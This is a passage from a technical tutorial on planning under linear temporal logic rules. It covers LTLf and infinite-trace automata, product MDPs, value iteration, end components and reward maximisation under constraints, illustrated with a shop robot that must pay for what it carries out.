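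A better simplifier would detect the contradiction *q* ∧ ¬*q*, but it might still miss the one in G (*p* ∨ (F *q* ∧ G ¬*q*)). This formula is also equivalent to G *p*. After a label with neither *p* nor *q*, its remainder contains F *q* ∧ G ¬*q*. No trajectory can satisfy this, but rewriting leaves it in place for as long as *q* stays false. Kupferman and Vardi call a formula "pathologically safe" if a trajectory can violate it without any finite part of it showing why in this step-by-step sense. They do not expect such formulas to be common, because they contain redundancy. A compiler can handle them by testing whether each new remainder is satisfiable and replacing it with FALSE if not.

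### Trajectories that end

A shopping trip has a last step, and repeating that step's label forever is only a way to fit the trip to standard LTL. Bacchus and Kabanza do the same. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), instead study LTLf, a version of the logic that applies directly to finite sequences. In LTLf, G φ means that φ holds at every step through the last step, and F φ means that φ holds at some step no later than the last. X φ requires a next step, so it is false at the last step whatever φ is.

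This can change whether a formula is true. For example, G (*holding* → X *bought*) requires that whenever the robot holds the trinket, it has paid by the following step. The honest trip satisfies this formula if the last label repeats for ever. Under LTLf the trip violates it, because the robot is still holding the trinket at the last step and no step follows. To excuse the last step, a designer can replace X *bought* with ¬X ¬*bought*, which means "if there is a next step, *bought* is true there".

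The change is greater for rules about the long run. In standard LTL, G F *p* means that *p* is true infinitely often, and F G *p* means that *p* is true at every step from some point on. In LTLf, both mean that *p* is true at the last step. For example, a rule to keep returning to the charger becomes a rule to finish at the charger.

In exchange, every LTLf formula has an ordinary finite automaton, including formulas that are neither safe nor co-safe in standard LTL. The automaton can wait until the sequence ends and accept or reject according to the state it has reached. For G (*request* → F *grant*), two states suffice:

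| Current state | *grant* | *request* without *grant* | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | Nothing owed | Owed | Nothing owed |
| Owed | Nothing owed | Owed | Owed |

A finite sequence satisfies the formula if it ends in "Nothing owed". An infinite trajectory has no final state, and formulas of this kind are easy to misclassify. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) lists "if region C is visited, then region D must be visited afterwards" as something a co-safe formula can express. Under the paper's own definition, the natural reading of this sentence is not co-safe. A robot that never visits C satisfies it, but no finite part of the trip guarantees this, because the robot could still visit C later and then never reach D.

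De Giacomo and Vardi's translation starts with an alternating automaton, which can follow several requirements at once and whose number of states grows only linearly with the size of the formula. Converting this into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same letter, can increase the size exponentially. A planner needs a deterministic automaton, which has one next state per letter. The subset construction produces one by tracking every state the nondeterministic automaton could be in, which can increase the size exponentially again. De Giacomo and Vardi still describe this step as "doable in practice" for finite sequences, whereas it is notoriously difficult for infinite ones.

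De Giacomo and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that formulas with only past operators have the same expressive power as LTLf but take exponentially less computation to convert to a deterministic automaton. The W rule can be written naturally in this form as "whenever the robot carries an item out, it has paid at that step or earlier". But translating an existing LTLf formula into past form takes a lot of computation, so the designer has to write the rule that way from the start.

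LTLf cannot express, for example, that a sequence has an even number of steps, although a two-state automaton can check this. De Giacomo and Vardi therefore propose LDLf, which adds regular expressions to the logic without making satisfiability harder in the worst case. Smith and Vardi (2025), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, allow nondeterministic automata inside the formulas, and satisfiability is still in PSPACE.

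### Rules about the infinite future

If a robot works in a shop indefinitely, its designer may want it to recharge again and again (G F *p*) or eventually to settle at its dock for good (F G *p*). Progression doesn't help with either formula because, whatever label it reads, the remaining formula is equivalent to the original. The automaton therefore has only one state and stores no information about the run. Whether these formulas hold depends on how often *p* is true in the long run.

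Büchi, McNaughton and Rabin developed automata for infinite sequences in the 1960s, as Kupferman, in *Automata Theory and Model Checking*, recounts, to solve decision problems in mathematics and logic. These automata read letters in the usual way but accept or reject according to which states they visit infinitely often. For both G F *p* and F G *p*, it is enough to record whether *p* was true in the latest label:

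| Current state | Label with *p* | Label without *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No |

A Büchi automaton accepts a sequence if it visits some accepting state infinitely often. With Yes as the accepting state, the table is a deterministic Büchi automaton for G F *p*. The request table works the same way on infinite sequences, with "Nothing owed" as the accepting state.

No choice of accepting states makes the table work for F G *p*, and no larger deterministic Büchi automaton works either. If one did, it would have to reach an accepting state after reading finitely many labels with *p*, because the formula is true when *p* holds forever. If it then read one label without *p*, it would have to reach an accepting state again after finitely many more labels with *p*, because the formula would still be true if *p* held from then on. Repeating this forever produces a sequence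 that visits accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton accepts it. But *p* is false infinitely often in this sequence, so F G *p* is false. The argument relies on determinism, which ensures that later labels cannot change the visits already made.

Kasenberg and Scheutz used Rabin automata, which have a more flexible acceptance condition, in their work on conflicting norms. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets of states, (Fin, Inf), and accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, it visits the states in Fin only finitely often and some state in Inf infinitely often. With Inf = {Yes}, the two-state table becomes a deterministic Rabin automaton for F G *p* if Fin = {No}, and is again an automaton for G F *p* if Fin is empty.

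Rules that combine several recurring tasks suit a generalised Büchi automaton, which has several accepting sets and accepts a run only if it visits each set infinitely often. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example G F *a* ∧ G F *b* ∧ G ¬*c*, which could require a robot to keep visiting both the charger and the delivery desk and never enter the storeroom. They place the accepting condition on transitions, so the automaton needs only two states, one for normal operation and one that traps a robot that has entered the storeroom. Converting this into an ordinary Büchi automaton, with one accepting set, would fix the order in which the automaton counts the visits.

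### Guesses and chance

A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can handle F G *p* without Rabin's condition. It starts in a waiting state, where it can read any label, and at some point it moves to an accepting state, where it checks *p*. It stays there as long as *p* is true and fails at the first label without *p*. The automaton accepts a sequence if at least one of its runs succeeds. For example, if *p* becomes permanently true at step 100, a run that starts checking at step 100 succeeds, even though runs that start checking earlier may fail.

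Computer scientists describe a nondeterministic automaton as guessing the future, which can lead a planner to compute the wrong probability when the future is random. Suppose the shop will be open at the next step with probability 0.5, whatever the robot does. The formula (X *open*) ∨ (X ¬*open*) is always true. A valid nondeterministic automaton for it could split immediately into two branches, one that accepts if the shop is open at the next step and one that accepts if it is closed. If the planner combines this automaton with the MDP and treats the branches as choices for the robot, each choice succeeds with probability 0.5, so the planner computes a probability of 0.5 instead of the correct value, 1.

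Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* (2016), construct an automaton that confines guessing to a form the agent can manage. An initial component guesses which subformulas that begin with G will eventually be true. A deterministic component then checks the guess and decides on acceptance. For F G *p*, the only such subformula is G *p*, so the guess amounts to "*p* will be true from now on":

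| Current state | Label with *p* | Label without *p* | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | To Checking |
| Checking (accepting) | Checking | Failed | None |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | None |

The jump reads no label. Oura and colleagues make it an extra action for the agent that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. The timing of this action affects the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose *p* means that the robot is docked, each attempt to dock succeeds with probability 0.8, and a docked robot can stay docked indefinitely. A robot that jumps before its first attempt satisfies the formula with probability 0.8, while one that keeps trying and jumps only after it has docked satisfies it with probability 1. For G F *p*, the deterministic Büchi automaton is enough, so no jump is needed.

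Limit-determinism alone does not guarantee correct probabilities. The faulty automaton for the shop's opening is also limit-deterministic, because each of its branches is deterministic after the split. Sickert and Křetínský state in *MoChiBA* that only a special subclass of these automata can replace Rabin automata for computing exact probabilities. In the construction of Sickert and colleagues, as Oura and colleagues describe it, the initial component is also deterministic except for the jumps. An agent can therefore wait to see whether the shop is open instead of guessing.

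### Sizes and tools

A nondeterministic Büchi automaton for an LTL formula can need a number of states exponential in the formula's length. Kupferman and Vardi prove that, for a safe formula of length $n$, an automaton that recognises every bad prefix may need a doubly exponential number, between $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}}$ and $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ in the worst case.

Their proof uses a formula about whether the string of $k$ binary digits after a marker also appeared before it. The length of the formula grows only with the square of $k$, but the automaton must record which of the $2^k$ possible strings have appeared. When $k = 5$, there are 32 possible strings and more than four billion possible sets of them to distinguish.

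Kupferman and Vardi avoid the second exponential blow-up by using an automaton that recognises at least one bad prefix of every violation, though not necessarily the shortest. This works for model checking, where the automaton can be nondeterministic. A planner still has to make the automaton deterministic, which can reintroduce the second exponential blow-up.

The rules in this shop are far from the worst case, but the size of their automaton depends on whether the automaton or the environment records what the robot has paid for. For $n$ items, the W rules joined into a single formula need $2^n + 1$ states (1,025 for ten items), one for each set of items the robot may have paid for and one for a violation. The G versions joined in the same way need only two states, because the model of the shop already stores *bought* for each item. Storing these values can add just as many combinations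 to the environment.

Size is more likely to be a problem for automata that read infinite sequences. Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *From linear temporal logic and limit-deterministic Büchi automata to deterministic parity automata*, report that deterministic parity automata often grow very fast in practice. These automata give each state a number and accept a run according to whether the most important number that recurs forever is even or odd. Sickert and colleagues found that limit-deterministic automata can be significantly smaller than deterministic Rabin automata. Smaller automata help with planning because the size of the product of the automaton and the MDP is the limiting factor, as Sickert and Křetínský explain.

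Designers rarely need to write their own translator. Spot, a library from 2003, converts LTL into Büchi automata and lets the user favour either small automata or deterministic ones. Bayat and colleagues still used it in their 2026 translation tests. Owl, a library from the Technical University of Munich, and the related tool Rabinizer produce Rabin, parity and limit-deterministic automata. MoChiBA adds limit-deterministic automata to the probabilistic model checker PRISM. For finite sequences, WhiteMech's LTLf2DFA translates LTLf formulas into deterministic finite automata.

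Many planning problems need only the simplest of these automata. Kasenberg and Scheutz used Rabin automata in 2018, but the 2020 ShopWorld planner accepts only safe and co-safe formulas. This excludes G F *p*, which Kasenberg and colleagues considered a small loss because their agents mostly produce finite trajectories. In 2026, Xuan and Wang likewise restricted both the objective and the constraint to co-safe formulas. Once the automaton for a co-safe formula reaches an accepting state, the formula stays satisfied whatever the agent does next, so the planner only has to reach one.

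## Joining the automaton to the environment and solving

The shop produces labels and each automaton reads them, so a planner can run the shop and the automata together. This gives a product MDP, whose states pair a state of the environment with the current state of each automaton. Because the automata's states record the relevant history, standard planning methods apply.

### The product MDP

Suppose the designer has given the agent specifications $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$, each with a deterministic automaton. Let $\delta_i(q, \ell)$ be the state that automaton $i$ moves to from state $q$ on reading label $\ell$. A product state is a tuple $(s, q_1, \dots, q_n)$, the actions are those of the original MDP, and the transition probabilities are

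$$P_\otimes\big((s, q_1, \dots, q_n), a, (s', q_1', \dots, q_n')\big) = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q_i' = \delta_i(q_i, L(s')) \text{ for every } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The automata are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the environment. Kasenberg and colleagues start the product after the automata have read the label of $s_0$, so that a rule broken at step 0 counts as broken.

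For ShopWorld, let the robot have 50 dollars and never put down what it has paid for. Six environment states remain, and two automata with two states each give $6 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ product states. The robot can reach only six of them:

| State of the shop | Prohibition | Errand |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, empty-handed | In force | Pending |
| Inside, holding the unpaid trinket | In force | Pending |
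| Inside, holding the paid trinket | In force | Pending |
| Outside, empty-handed | In force | Pending |
| Outside, with the unpaid trinket | Violated | Done |
| Outside, with the paid trinket | In force | Done |

The other 18 are contradictory, such as the robot being outside with an unpaid trinket while the prohibition is still in force. The automata add no information here because the trip ends at the door, where the state of the shop already shows what happened. If the robot could walk back in with whatever it was holding, 12 product states would be reachable. "Inside, empty-handed" could then mean that the robot has just arrived or that it has stolen the trinket and returned it, and only the automata would distinguish the two cases.

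### A policy with memory

The product matters more in a shop whose state does not record payment. Suppose the designer uses the rule (¬*exitWithItem*) W *pay*, and the till and the door are at opposite ends of an aisle. A robot that obeys the rule carries the trinket down the aisle to the till, pays, and returns up the aisle to the door. It is in the state "in the aisle with the trinket" both before and after paying, so a stationary policy for the shop has to behave the same way both times, as in the three-state world. In the product, a stationary policy can go to the till from (aisle with trinket, Unpaid) and to the door from (aisle with trinket, Paid).

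To follow this policy in the real shop, the robot updates the automaton's state after each step and looks up the action for the resulting pair of shop and automaton states. Kasenberg and Scheutz update the automaton's state with the recursion $\hat q_0 = \delta(q_0, L(s_0))$ and $\hat q_t = \delta(\hat q_{t-1}, L(s_t))$. A policy that depends only on the product state is therefore a policy with memory in the shop, where the robot has to remember only the automaton's state.

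As with the enlarged MDPs of Thiébaux and colleagues, the planner can search the product without missing a better policy for the original MDP. *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2018) states that every policy for the original MDP, however complicated its use of history, has a counterpart in the product that satisfies the formula with the same probability.

### Reaching and avoiding states

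For a co-safe formula, the highest probability of satisfaction is the highest probability of reaching a product state that contains an accepting automaton state. For a safe formula, the planner finds the lowest probability of reaching Violated and subtracts it from 1.

People who verify a system usually want a guarantee that covers every policy, so they instead subtract the highest probability of reaching Violated from 1. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a 2011 tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives the example of a machine that should issue a warning before it shuts down. The machine skips the warning with probability 0.2, so the guarantee is 0.8.

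Let $T$ be the set of target states and $x_s$ the highest probability of reaching $T$ from product state $s$. Then $x_s = 1$ for every state in $T$, $x_s = 0$ for every state from which no path leads to $T$, and for the rest

$$x_s = \max_a \sum_{s'} P_\otimes(s,a,s')\, x_{s'}.$$

To see how this works, suppose the shop's card reader is unreliable. Each attempt to buy succeeds with probability 0.7, does nothing with probability 0.2, and blocks the robot's card for good with probability 0.1. The robot should complete the errand without breaking the prohibition, so the only target is the product state in which it is outside with the paid trinket. A robot with a blocked card can only steal or go home without the trinket, so its value is 0. Let $x_E$, $x_H$ and $x_P$ be the values inside the shop when the robot is empty-handed, holding the unpaid trinket and holding the paid one. The equations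 are

$$x_P = 1, \qquad x_E = x_H, \qquad x_H = \max(0.7\,x_P + 0.2\,x_H,\; x_E).$$

The two terms in the maximum belong to buy and putDown. Leaving at that point would be theft, which is worth 0.

Value iteration solves such equations by repeated substitution. It starts with 1 for the target and 0 for everything else, and computes each new value from the previous round's values:

$$x_s^{(n+1)} = \max_a \sum_{s'} P_\otimes(s,a,s')\, x_{s'}^{(n)}.$$

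After $n$ rounds, $x_s^{(n)}$ is the highest probability of reaching the target within $n$ steps.

| Rounds | $x_E$ | $x_H$ | $x_P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.868 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.8736 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.8736 | 0.87472 | 1 |

$x_E$ and $x_H$ approach 0.875, the solution of $x_H = 0.7 + 0.2\,x_H$. The robot could satisfy either specification alone with certainty, but it can satisfy both on only seven trips in eight.

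A linear program gives the exact answer. It minimises the sum of the values, subject to each value being at least as large as what every action offers:

$$\text{minimise } x_E + x_H + x_P \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_P \ge 1,\;\; x_E \ge x_H,\;\; x_H \ge x_E,\;\; x_H \ge 0.7\,x_P + 0.2\,x_H.$$

The solution is again 1 for $x_P$ and 0.875 for the other two. The minimisation is necessary because the equations have other solutions, such as $x_E = x_H = 0.95$. This also satisfies them because pickUp and putDown form a loop that only requires the two values to be equal. The true probabilities are the smallest solution, which value iteration finds because it starts from 0.

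Most programs stop value iteration when no value changes by more than some threshold, but this doesn't guarantee that the values are within that threshold of the truth. In an example by Forejt and colleagues, the program stops after 23 rounds with a threshold of 0.001, but one value is still 0.00151 too low. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), the problem also affects practical benchmarks, and the widely used model checkers PRISM and Storm run plain value iteration by default. The paper's method also computes the probability that the target is still reachable after $k$ steps, which limits how much further the original value can rise. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) reports that such guarantees often take almost no extra time.

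Software that maximises expected reward can compute the same probabilities. Kasenberg and colleagues reward each step by the change in a satisfaction score, which is 1 for a completed co-safe formula, −1 for a violated safe formula and 0 otherwise. The rewards along a trajectory add up to its final score minus its initial one, so maximising the expected total for the errand maximises the probability of completing it. The sum must be undiscounted, because discounting favours early success over likely success. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a route that is certain to succeed on the tenth action has a value of $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$, so the planner would instead choose a gamble that succeeds on the first action half the time, which has a value of 0.5.

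### A robot that waits for ever

A planner can know the right values and still act badly. Suppose the card reader works perfectly and the robot also has an action "wait", which changes nothing. The robot can complete the honest trip with certainty from any of the three states inside the shop, so each has the value 1. Waiting keeps the robot in a state with value 1, and every step towards leaving with a paid-for trinket also leads to a state with value 1. A planner that picks any action with the highest value may therefore choose to wait at every step. The robot then never leaves the shop, so its probability of completing the honest trip is 0.

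Baier and colleagues warn about this with a two-state example, in which one action stays in the same state and the other goes to the target. Removing the wait action from the shop would not help, because the robot could pick up the trinket and put it down again forever. The same problem occurs with the faulty card reader, where buy and putDown tie at $x_H$. Buy is worth $0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.875 = 0.875$, and putDown is worth $x_E = 0.875$.

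The error arises only when the agent has to reach something. A robot that just has to avoid Violated can wait indefinitely, and it can choose any action with the lowest probability of violation.

Forejt and colleagues repair value iteration by recording an action for each state during the computation and replacing it only when another action gives a strictly higher value. With the reliable card reader, the state with the paid trinket reaches the value 1 in the first round, through leaveStore. The state with the unpaid trinket follows in the second round, through buy, and the empty-handed state in the third, through pickUp. After that, waiting and putDown are equally good but never strictly better, so the planner keeps the actions that make progress. This method requires every state other than the target to start at 0. Many programs save time by first finding all the states with value 1 and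 fixing their values, but then no action in those states can give a strictly higher value.

Another solution, used by Kasenberg and Scheutz, is to choose at random among all the best actions, giving each a non-zero probability. The robot then escapes every such loop with probability 1, though it may waste time. If it chooses between buy and putDown with equal probability, it puts the trinket down and picks it up again once, on average, before each attempt to pay. Kasenberg and colleagues mention that this delay can be avoided by adding a small penalty for every step, used only to break ties between policies that satisfy the specifications equally well.

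### End components

Whether a safe or co-safe formula is satisfied depends only on whether the robot reaches certain states, but a rule such as "return to the charger again and again" depends on what the robot does for ever. The planner therefore has to find the parts of the product where the robot can stay for ever while satisfying the formula.

An end component consists of a set of product states and, for each of them, a non-empty set of permitted actions. It has to meet two conditions:

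- no permitted action has any chance of leading out of the set
- the robot can get from any state in the set to any other by permitted actions.

With a Büchi automaton, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. With a Rabin automaton, it is accepting if, for at least one pair (Fin, Inf), it contains no state in Fin and at least one in Inf.

For example, suppose a robot guards the shop at night under the rule G F *charging*. It starts at the entrance, and the charger is in the back room, across a wet floor. Crossing the floor succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the robot falls over and stays where it is. In the back room, it can move freely between the charger and a window. Waiting at the entrance and lying on the floor are both end components, but neither is accepting. The charger and the window, with the moves between them, form an accepting end component. The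 highest probability of satisfying the rule is therefore the highest probability of reaching the back room, which is 0.9.

The general result has the same form: the maximum probability of satisfying an LTL formula equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. One half of the argument is that a robot which has reached such a component can satisfy the formula with probability 1. It restricts itself to the permitted actions and gives each a non-zero probability, so it visits every state in the component infinitely often. (A robot that waited at the window for ever would be making the error from the previous section again.)

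Conversely, a robot can satisfy the formula only by ending up in an accepting end component. If it takes some action in some state infinitely often, then with probability 1 every possible outcome of that action also occurs infinitely often. The states and actions that recur for ever therefore form an end component. If this component is not accepting, the trajectory violates the formula. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis studied the problem in 1995, and Baier and Katoen's textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) gives the algorithm that Kasenberg and Scheutz use to find the components.

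With a Rabin automaton, a large end component can fail the test while a smaller one inside it passes. For example, if the specification is F G *docked* and a robot can dock and undock at any time, all its states together form one end component. This component is not accepting because it includes undocked states, which belong to Fin. But staying docked is also an end component, and it is accepting. An algorithm can find it by deleting the Fin states of each pair and then searching the remaining states.

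Once the planner has found the accepting end components, an ordinary reachability problem remains. Fu, Han and Topcu (2015), in *Optimal control in Markov decision processes via distributed optimization*, merge all the states in these components into a single sink and give a reward of 1 for entering it. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, note that if one policy satisfies a formula with probability 1, typically many others do too, possibly infinitely many.

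### The cost of many rules

This takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Baier and colleagues point out that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even just to decide whether the probability is 1. They add that useful formulas tend to be short, so the running time for a single formula is often not a serious problem in practice.

The number of product states can grow exponentially with the number of formulas. Each two-state automaton can double it, so with twenty of them, six environment states can become $6 \times 2^{20} = 6{,}291{,}456$ product states, and with thirty, more than six billion. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's 2018 system, the number of actions also grows exponentially, because the planner decides at every step whether to suspend each norm. They say that their method quickly becomes intractable even for moderately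 large sets of norms.

How much the product grows in practice depends on how many combinations of states the agent can reach. Consider a one-visit shop with ten items, a robot that can afford them all, and a separate prohibition and errand for each item. There are $2 \times 3^{10} = 118{,}098$ environment states, since each item is unheld, held unpaid or held paid, and the robot is inside or outside. The full product with all twenty automata has about 124 billion states, but only 118,098 are reachable because the environment state determines the state of every automaton, just as it does with one item. A program that starts from the initial state and adds states as it discovers them builds only the reachable ones.

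At the other extreme, suppose twenty rules each forbid a different aisle. A robot that roams the shop can break any of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of them. If breaking any one rule counts as failure, the designer can join the rules with "and" and use a single two-state automaton. The large product is necessary only if the planner must track which rules the robot has broken, as it does when some rules may be broken and others may not.

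Knowledge of the environment can also shrink an automaton before the planner builds the product. Fu and colleagues had a robot visit four regions of a grid repeatedly, in two ordered pairs. Since the robot can't be in two places at once, many labels never occur, and removing the states that only those labels lead to left an automaton with 14 states. A rule can be dropped altogether if it makes no difference in the environment, such as a rule about watches in a shop that sells none. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest using heuristics to guess which rules are likely to be relevant, but they leave this to future work, and a wrong guess would mean planning without a rule that applies.

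Symbolic methods keep all the reachable states but store them more compactly. They represent the model as a decision diagram, which stores repeated structure once, whereas a sparse matrix lists every possible transition. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* reports tests in which the sparse-matrix engine solved 73 of 96 problems, more than either engine that uses decision diagrams, but several problems were solvable only with decision diagrams. Merging states that behave alike was extremely effective on models with a compact diagram and few distinct kinds of state.

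*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes value iteration as the most common method in these tools because it scales well. Forejt and colleagues used it in 2011 on models from PRISM's benchmark collection with between 166,016 and 1,870,338 states, on a machine with 8 GB of memory. They left out linear programming because it could not handle models of this size. The number of states did not reliably predict solving time. The largest model took 16.6 seconds, but one of the smallest took more than ten minutes because its values needed 90,861 iterations to converge. In *A storm is Coming* (2017), the sparse-matrix engine of Storm, a newer tool, was consistently faster than the corresponding engine in PRISM.

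Fu and colleagues found that a standard linear programming solver failed on a grid of 1,000 by 100 cells. They then split the grid into 40 regions and solved the parts together, which took 25,342 seconds, or about seven hours. The grid had only about 81,000 states, a size that value iteration often handles in seconds, and the task involved no temporal logic, so the difficulty probably came from the linear program.

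## Maximising reward while keeping a rule

A designer can maximise reward while treating the rule as a constraint. The constraint can require the rule to hold with the highest attainable probability, or only with a probability of at least a chosen threshold.

### Removing the actions that endanger the rule

If the rule is safe and must hold with the highest attainable probability, the planner can work in two stages. It first computes $v(s)$, the lowest probability of reaching Violated from each product state $s$. In each state it then keeps only the actions for which

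$$\sum_{s'} P_\otimes(s,a,s')\, v(s') = v(s),$$

and maximises the reward with what remains. An action that fails this test raises the probability of a violation however well the robot behaves afterwards, so no policy that keeps the rule as well as possible ever takes it. The robot can combine the remaining actions in any way without adding to the risk. What is left is an ordinary MDP with a reward, so some stationary policy for the product is optimal.

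In ShopWorld, $v(s)$ is 0 everywhere inside the shop, and the test removes only the action of leaving with the unpaid trinket. The robot with 50 dollars then buys the trinket, and the robot with 20 dollars leaves with nothing.

The method also works where bad luck can break the rule. After a violation, however, $v(s)$ is 1 whatever the robot does, so every action passes the test. A robot that has shoplifted once by accident may then steal more items, unless the designer also counts violations.

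### A rule the robot can always keep later

Now suppose a robot works in the shop indefinitely. The reward is 1 for each step on the shop floor and 0 for each step at the charger, and the robot can move between the two in one step. The rule is G F *charging*. No single action endangers this rule, because the robot can always charge later, so the test removes no actions. A robot that then maximises reward stays on the shop floor forever and breaks the rule with certainty.

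If we search only among policies that keep the rule, there may be no best one. In the table, the robot is on the shop floor at step 0 and $\gamma = 0.9$.

| When the robot charges | Average reward per step | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10th step | 0.9 | 9.46 |
| Every 50th step | 0.98 | 9.995 |
| Every 100th step | 0.99 | 9.99997 |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | 1 | 6.98 |
| Never (breaks the rule) | 1 | 10 |

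Charging at longer regular intervals always improves both figures, but the average can't reach 1 with finite memory. The robot's position and memory together have only finitely many combinations, so if the robot charges infinitely often, some combination at the charger recurs with a positive long-run frequency, and the robot loses a fixed share of the reward. Doubling the gap after each visit achieves an average of 1, but the robot needs a counter that grows without limit.

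With discounting, the robot's first visit to the charger lowers the return whenever it happens, but a later visit lowers it less. The robot has to charge at some point, so policies that keep the rule can bring the return arbitrarily close to 10 but never reach it, even with unlimited memory.

The usual solution is to accept an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, which keeps the rule and comes within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the unattainable limit. If a loss of 0.01 in the average reward is acceptable, the robot can charge every 100th step. It can also avoid counting steps by leaving for the charger with probability 0.01 at each step on the shop floor and returning immediately afterwards. It then charges infinitely often with probability 1 and averages $1/1.01 \approx 0.990$. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, credit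 Wen and Topcu with a method that uses parity games to find $\varepsilon$-optimal policies for discounted rewards and a subclass of LTL formulas.

An $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is mathematically satisfactory, but a smaller $\varepsilon$ means rarer charging, and a real battery runs flat. This problem arises because the formula sets no deadline for charging. If the designer meant "charge at least once in any 100 consecutive steps", the rule is a safety property, and an automaton with about a hundred states can count the steps since the last charge. Removing the dangerous actions then works again and an optimal policy exists, although the product is larger.

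### Cost per cycle

Ding, Smith, Belta and Rus approached recurring tasks by changing what the planner optimises. In their 2011 work, Ding and colleagues consider formulas of the form G F $p$ ∧ $\psi$, where $\psi$ is any LTL formula and $p$ is an "optimizing proposition", such as *pickup* for a delivery robot. A cycle ends each time $p$ comes true. If action $a$ in state $s$ costs $g(s,a)$, the robot should minimise the average cost per cycle,

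$$J = \limsup_{N \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{N} g(s_t, a_t)}{C_N}\right],$$

where $C_N$ is one more than the number of cycles completed by step $N$. An average per step would be a poor measure here. A robot that waits in a cheap spot for ever has a low cost per step, but it completes no more cycles, so its cost per cycle is infinite.

Their method builds the product of the MDP and a Rabin automaton and finds the accepting end components that the robot can reach with probability 1. For each component, it looks for the policy that keeps cycling inside at the lowest average cost per cycle, and it then chooses the component where that average is lowest. The cost of reaching the component doesn't affect the result, because a finite cost divided by an ever-growing number of cycles tends to zero. A robot that wanders for a thousand steps before it starts cycling therefore scores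 as well as one that starts immediately.

Inside a component, an optimal policy has an average cost per cycle $\lambda$ and a table of relative costs $h(s)$, which compare the cost of starting from different states. Their optimality condition can be rearranged as

$$h(s) = \min_a \Big[ g(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\otimes(s,a,s')\, h(s') - \lambda \Pr(p \text{ holds next} \mid s,a) \Big].$$

When comparing actions, the planner therefore subtracts the average cost per cycle from the total cost each time a cycle is completed. Policy iteration looks for a solution by computing $\lambda$ and $h$ for the current policy, switching to better actions, and repeating. Before each switch, it checks that the new policy still visits accepting states infinitely often. If no improved policy passes this check, it stops and returns the current policy labelled "not optimal".

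In their test, a robot moving among ten locations had to pick up items repeatedly and drop each one off before picking up the next. The automaton had 13 states, and 31 of the 130 product states were reachable. Starting from one policy, the algorithm reduced the average cost per pick-up from 330 to 62.4. It found the optimum within two or three updates from every starting policy they tried.

They can guarantee this result only if the component is "unichain", meaning that every stationary policy ends up circulating in a single set of states. The charging example helps to explain why. Suppose the robot must both pick up items and charge infinitely often, with *pickup* as the optimising proposition. If each round has a cost of 10 and a detour to the charger adds 4, charging in every $n$th round gives an average cost of $10 + 4/n$ per round. Charging less often again always lowers the average,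 and the stationary policy with the lowest average cost skips the charger and fails the check.

Ding and Smith, again with Belta and Rus, extended the method in *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014) to rules that no policy can keep with certainty. The planner now minimises cost per cycle over all policies that maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, and the algorithm is optimal for a fragment of LTL. The expected cost is conditional on success, so it excludes costs from failed runs. In *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2013), Svoreňová, Černá and Belta called the existing solutions sub-optimal and used ideas from model checking and game theory to find an optimal one.

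### Discounted reward under any LTL rule

The rewards a robot collects early on do not affect its long-run average reward, but the designer may care most about this early behaviour. Kalagarla and colleagues therefore maximise discounted reward over policies that satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1. They assume at least one such policy exists, which a model checker can confirm beforehand.

They first turn the rule into a reachability problem, using a result by Hahn and colleagues. They copy the product of the Markov decision process and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, then add a final state. Every accepting transition in the copy leads to this state with some fixed probability, so a policy that keeps making accepting transitions eventually reaches it. A policy therefore satisfies the formula with probability 1 exactly when it reaches the final state with probability 1.

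The program then works with two tables of expected visit counts, one entry for each state and action. The discounted counts $y(s,a)$ determine the reward, and the undiscounted counts $x(s,a)$ in the copy show whether the robot reaches the final state. Both tables have to come from the same policy, so in every state that the robot visits they must give each action the same share:

$$\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')} = \frac{y(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} y(s,a')}.$$

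This condition isn't linear, so Kalagarla and colleagues add a yes-or-no variable for each state and action and allow at most one "yes" per state. The policy is then deterministic, the shares are all 0 or 1, and the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program.

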